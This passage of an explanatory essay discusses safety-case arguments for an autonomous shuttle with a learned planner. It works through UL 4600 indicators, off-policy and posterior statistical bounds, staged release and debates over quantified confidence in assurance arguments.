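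### Indicators that test the argument

UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators (SPIs), measurements that can show that a claim in the safety case is false. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, Koopman and Kane (2021) explain that an SPI needs a measured quantity, a threshold and a claim that fails when the quantity crosses the threshold. A metric that lacks any of these may still be useful to engineers, but it isn't an SPI. The shuttle's average learned reward would not qualify, because it has no threshold at which a safety claim becomes false.

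Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators, such as unexpected emergency stops, are supposed to give a warning first. The standard doesn't allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone. Ratiu and colleagues point out that a violated indicator refutes its claim, but a claim can be false even when its indicator is not violated. They suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If the shuttle injured someone and no leading indicator had crossed its threshold beforehand, the operator would know that its set of indicators was inadequate.

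### An argument for the shuttle

The operator's top claim is that risk is acceptable on this route, in daylight and without snow. As in the SOTIF example, the operator sets a limit of one injury per million trips and allots half of it to pedestrians who step out, which happens on 1% of trips. A simplified argument could look like this:

1. The operator has searched systematically for the hazards of this route.
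2. When a pedestrian steps out, the shuttle injures someone at most once in 20,000 encounters.
   - 2a. The new planner brakes too late in at most 4.2% of encounters. (Off-policy bound)
   - 2b. When it does, a separate emergency brake fails at most once in 1,000 times. (Track tests)
3. All other hazards together cause at most one injury per two million trips.
4. The demonstrations were adequate for training the planner. (Posterior bound)
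5. If any of these claims becomes false, the operator will notice and respond in time.

Multiplying 2a by 2b gives one injury in about 24,000 encounters, which satisfies claim 2. The 4.2% bound only has to limit how often the shuttle needs its emergency brake; it would be far too weak to prove the shuttle safe by itself. The brake tests must reproduce the situations in which the planner brakes late. If the planner and the emergency brake both tend to fail in low sun, tests in ordinary light would overstate the brake's reliability.

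### The off-policy bound

Claim 2a comes from HCOPE. Suppose the old planner's log contains 2,000 encounters with pedestrians who stepped out, each involving three decisions, and the planner never braked too late. The operator sets the return to 1 for an encounter with timely braking and 0 otherwise. With an error rate of 0.025, the empirical Bernstein inequality gives an upper limit of 4.2% on how often the new planner would brake too late. About 3,700 brake tests without a failure would establish claim 2b at the same error rate, so both claims would hold together with 95% confidence.

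The narrow claim is that the new planner brakes too late in at most 4.2% of encounters *like those in the log*. It rests on these assumptions:

| Assumption | Evidence for it | What would defeat it | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log holds the old planner's true action probabilities | Rerunning the old planner on saved inputs reproduces them | A logging error, or a remote assistant who chose some actions | Average importance weight outside 0.98 to 1.02 |
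| The new planner enters encounters in the same way as the old one | Matching approach speeds on a test track | The new planner approaches crossings faster | Average approach speed above the logged range |
| The route and its pedestrians have not changed | Recent counts of step-outs by street and hour | A new school, or people who have learned that the shuttle yields | Step-outs on more than 1.5% of trips in a month |
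| The engineers fixed the planner and the method before using the log | Dated records | Engineers tuned the planner on the same encounters | Any second calculation on the same log |

The operator also needs an indicator for the claim itself. A single late stop is weak evidence for or against the claim, and Koopman and Kane note that some violations can be seen only in the history of a whole fleet. If the new planner brakes late in 4.2% of encounters, nine or more late stops in 100 encounters would happen less than 3% of the time, so nine is a reasonable threshold. At 200,000 trips a year, 100 encounters take about two and a half weeks.

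### The posterior bound

A posterior bound fits under claim 4, which concerns training data. The operator could estimate how much of the posterior favours the new planner over the old one. For each sampled reward, the operator would compare the two planners' expected returns and record only which is higher. Rescaling the reward doesn't change the result, so this comparison avoids the problem of arbitrary units that affects other posterior bounds. By Brown and Niekum's formula, if the new planner does at least as well under 961 of 1,000 independent samples, the operator can be 95% confident that it does so under at least 95% of the posterior.

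The narrow claim is that, given a stated prior and model of the drivers, the demonstrations make a reward that favours the old planner unlikely.

| Assumption | Evidence for it | What would defeat it | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward's features cover what the drivers cared about | Engineers match each hazard in the safety case to a feature | A hazard without a feature, such as passing close to cyclists | Any near miss whose cause no feature measures |
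| The model of the drivers is realistic | It predicts demonstrations kept out of training, and the result holds for several values of c | Drivers reacted to things the recordings don't show | More wrong predictions of new drivers' choices than the model allows |
| Simulated trips give the right feature totals for both planners | Simulating the old planner reproduces its log | Simulated traffic yields too readily | Totals in service outside the simulated range |
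| The sampler has explored the posterior | Independent runs agree | A run gets stuck near one set of weights | Runs that differ by more than one percentage point |

In the first row, UL 4600's prompts also serve as a checklist for missing features. Even so, deleting the posterior bound would not change the figures in claims 2 and 3. The bound gives some evidence about the quality of the training data but does not measure how often people get hurt.

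### Four smaller jobs

An operator could use such a bound to reject a bad planner before road tests. This requires a lower bound on how often the planner does something undesirable. A low HCOPE lower bound on performance isn't enough, because the log may just be too small. Suppose the limit is hard braking in 10% of step-outs, and the reweighted log gives 15% for a new candidate. The margin at 95% confidence is just under four percentage points, so the true rate is at least 11% and the operator can reject the candidate. Actions that the old planner never took are missing from the log, which makes this estimate too low. A rejection still holds in that case, but a pass is weak evidence of safety because the method can't detect a dangerous action that isn't in the log.

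HCOPE works best for checking small updates, because the weights stay close to 1 when the old and new planners are nearly the same. If an update is small enough to reduce the average squared weight of one decision from 1.05 to 1.001, the average for a 100-decision trip falls from 131 to about 1.1. Developers could then use the full log to show that hard braking had risen by no more than about a quarter of a percentage point, provided the planner randomises and few weights are extreme. That limit is useful for hard braking, which occurs on 2% of trips, but the same limit for injuries would permit 2,500 extra injuries per million trips. An average can also hide a specific fault, as Waymo's school-bus recall showed. UL 4600 requires developers to consider whether an update calls for new indicators, and to record which version of the software produced each measurement.

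**Deciding when to collect more demonstrations.** If the new planner scores better under only 900 of 1,000 sampled rewards, the engineers can examine the other 100. They may all give heavy weight to clearance from cyclists, in which case the engineers need more recordings of drivers passing cyclists. This use is the closest to what posterior bounds were designed for. A mistake here would waste recording time or make the driving worse, but it wouldn't weaken the separate limits on harm.

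**Setting the size of a staged release.** Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) observe in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that a product at launch needs assurance only for its first few months and first few vehicles, not its whole life. Experience from that period can justify the next. Claim 2a implies at most one late stop per 2,400 trips, so an operator willing to expect five before its first review can begin with 12,000 trips. Those should include about 120 step-outs. If the planner brakes in time in all of them, the rule of three lowers the limit from 4.2% to 2.5%, and the next stage can have 20,000 trips. If it also brakes in time throughout the second stage, the third can have about 53,000. The operator should divide its permitted error among the reviews and start again if the planner changes. Koopman and Wagner stress that even a small pilot requires deciding beforehand that the vehicle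 is expected to be safe enough.

In all four uses, either the bound concerns a common event or a mistake has limited consequences. To serve as the main proof of safety, an HCOPE bound would have to show that injuries occur on fewer than one trip in a million. The lowest limit that can be guaranteed from the shuttle's log is about 7%, which is 70,000 times too high. A posterior bound can't serve as the main proof because it isn't a rate of harm.

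### Should one number decide?

Koopman and Widen object to any single risk figure, even an accurate one. They imagine a vehicle that rolls through stop signs whenever a junction looks clear, which reduces rear-end collisions and improves safety overall. They expect people would still consider this an unreasonable risk because it automates breaking the law. A total also doesn't show who bears the risk. They point out that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department occurred around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district.

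Their objection applies to claim 2a. Suppose 5% of step-outs happen outside a school, and the planner brakes late in 40% of those but 2% of the rest. The overall rate is 3.9%, which satisfies the claim. The operator could calculate a separate bound for the school, but the log has only 100 encounters there. Even if the late-braking rate estimated from the reweighted log were zero, the guaranteed limit at the same error rate would be about 43%, too high to rule out the problem. If safety is a set of constraints, as Koopman and Widen propose, each constraint needs its own evidence, and for the school that probably means staged tests.

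Other researchers want more numbers in safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. But they also note that before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were too low, while engineers worried about seals in cold weather.

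In their method, Assurance 2.0, an assessor first checks that the argument is logically sound, then searches for defeaters (reasons why a claim might be false), and only then estimates confidence. They separate a probability inside a claim, such as the 4.2% in 2a, from the assessor's confidence that the claim is true. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of claim 2a if the log still represents the route, and 80% sure that it does. Confidence in 2a is then 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%. A log ten times longer could not raise this above 80%, but evidence that made the assessor 90% sure the log represents the route would raise it to about 86%. The operator would therefore do better to study the route before logging more trips.

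Extending such calculations to a whole safety case is harder. If 20 independent claims each have 95% confidence, multiplying them gives 36%. Adding up the 5% doubts, which is safer when the claims may be related, gives 100% doubt and so zero confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation for general use, because the result for the top claim is always very low. Their new method considers the reason an argument has several parts. For instance, two different tests of the same claim can raise confidence in it, while claims about separate hazards cannot replace one another.

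Practitioners remain doubtful of Assurance 2.0. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports that no more than two of the 19 practitioners in one study named it as a way to gain confidence. The paper adopts the method anyway, mainly to compare arguments. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simpler alternative, which is to count resolved doubts. If the operator had settled six of the eight assumptions in the two tables, it would write 6|8. This notation shows how many assumptions remain open, but it gives a missing cyclist feature the same weight as a sampler that needs another run.

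Strigini's conservative Bayesian inference avoids some of this difficulty because it needs only one prior judgement from the assessor, though the result depends heavily on that judgement. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, rely more on measured data. They studied an unmanned aircraft that uses a neural network to follow a runway's centreline, and built a second model to estimate the probability that the aircraft was within two metres of the line. If the probability of being outside that limit reached 30%, the safety claim no longer held, and the aircraft could slow down or stop.

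In simulated overcast weather at 12:15pm, one version of the network recognised only 1% of the moments when the aircraft was too far from the line. The second model recognised 99%, but also raised false alarms in 20% of the moments when the aircraft was close enough. Asaadi and colleagues call their validation "not exhaustive", and they chose the 30% threshold by engineering judgement. Their probability is a credible statement about position, which one can check against the true position in a simulator, but one cannot check a posterior over drivers' rewards that way.

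Their work is a published example of using a statistical estimate for a learned system in an assurance case. Dong and Huang (2021) give another in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, which combines how often a classifier receives each kind of input with tests of its robustness. Neither bounds the return of a policy trained on a learned reward. Companies may have such bounds in unpublished cases. The trucking company Gatik bases its safety case on UL 4600, according to UL Standards & Engagement, but the standard doesn't require companies to publish their safety cases.

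Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh's *High Confidence Policy Improvement* builds the test into training. Its algorithm limits the probability of returning a policy that performs below a set minimum, and returns no policy if none passes the test. A team under pressure to launch therefore can't quietly skip the test, as it could if engineers calculated a bound afterwards. An assessor could also examine the algorithm once and then concentrate on the data and settings for each release.

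The approach is compatible with Koopman and Widen's view if the user gives the algorithm a separate limit for each constraint, such as one on late braking outside the school. With only 100 encounters there, the algorithm would probably return no policy, which would be right until the operator had run more tests. But it can enforce only the limits that someone has written down, so a planner that blocked a fire engine would pass every test if nobody had included fire engines.
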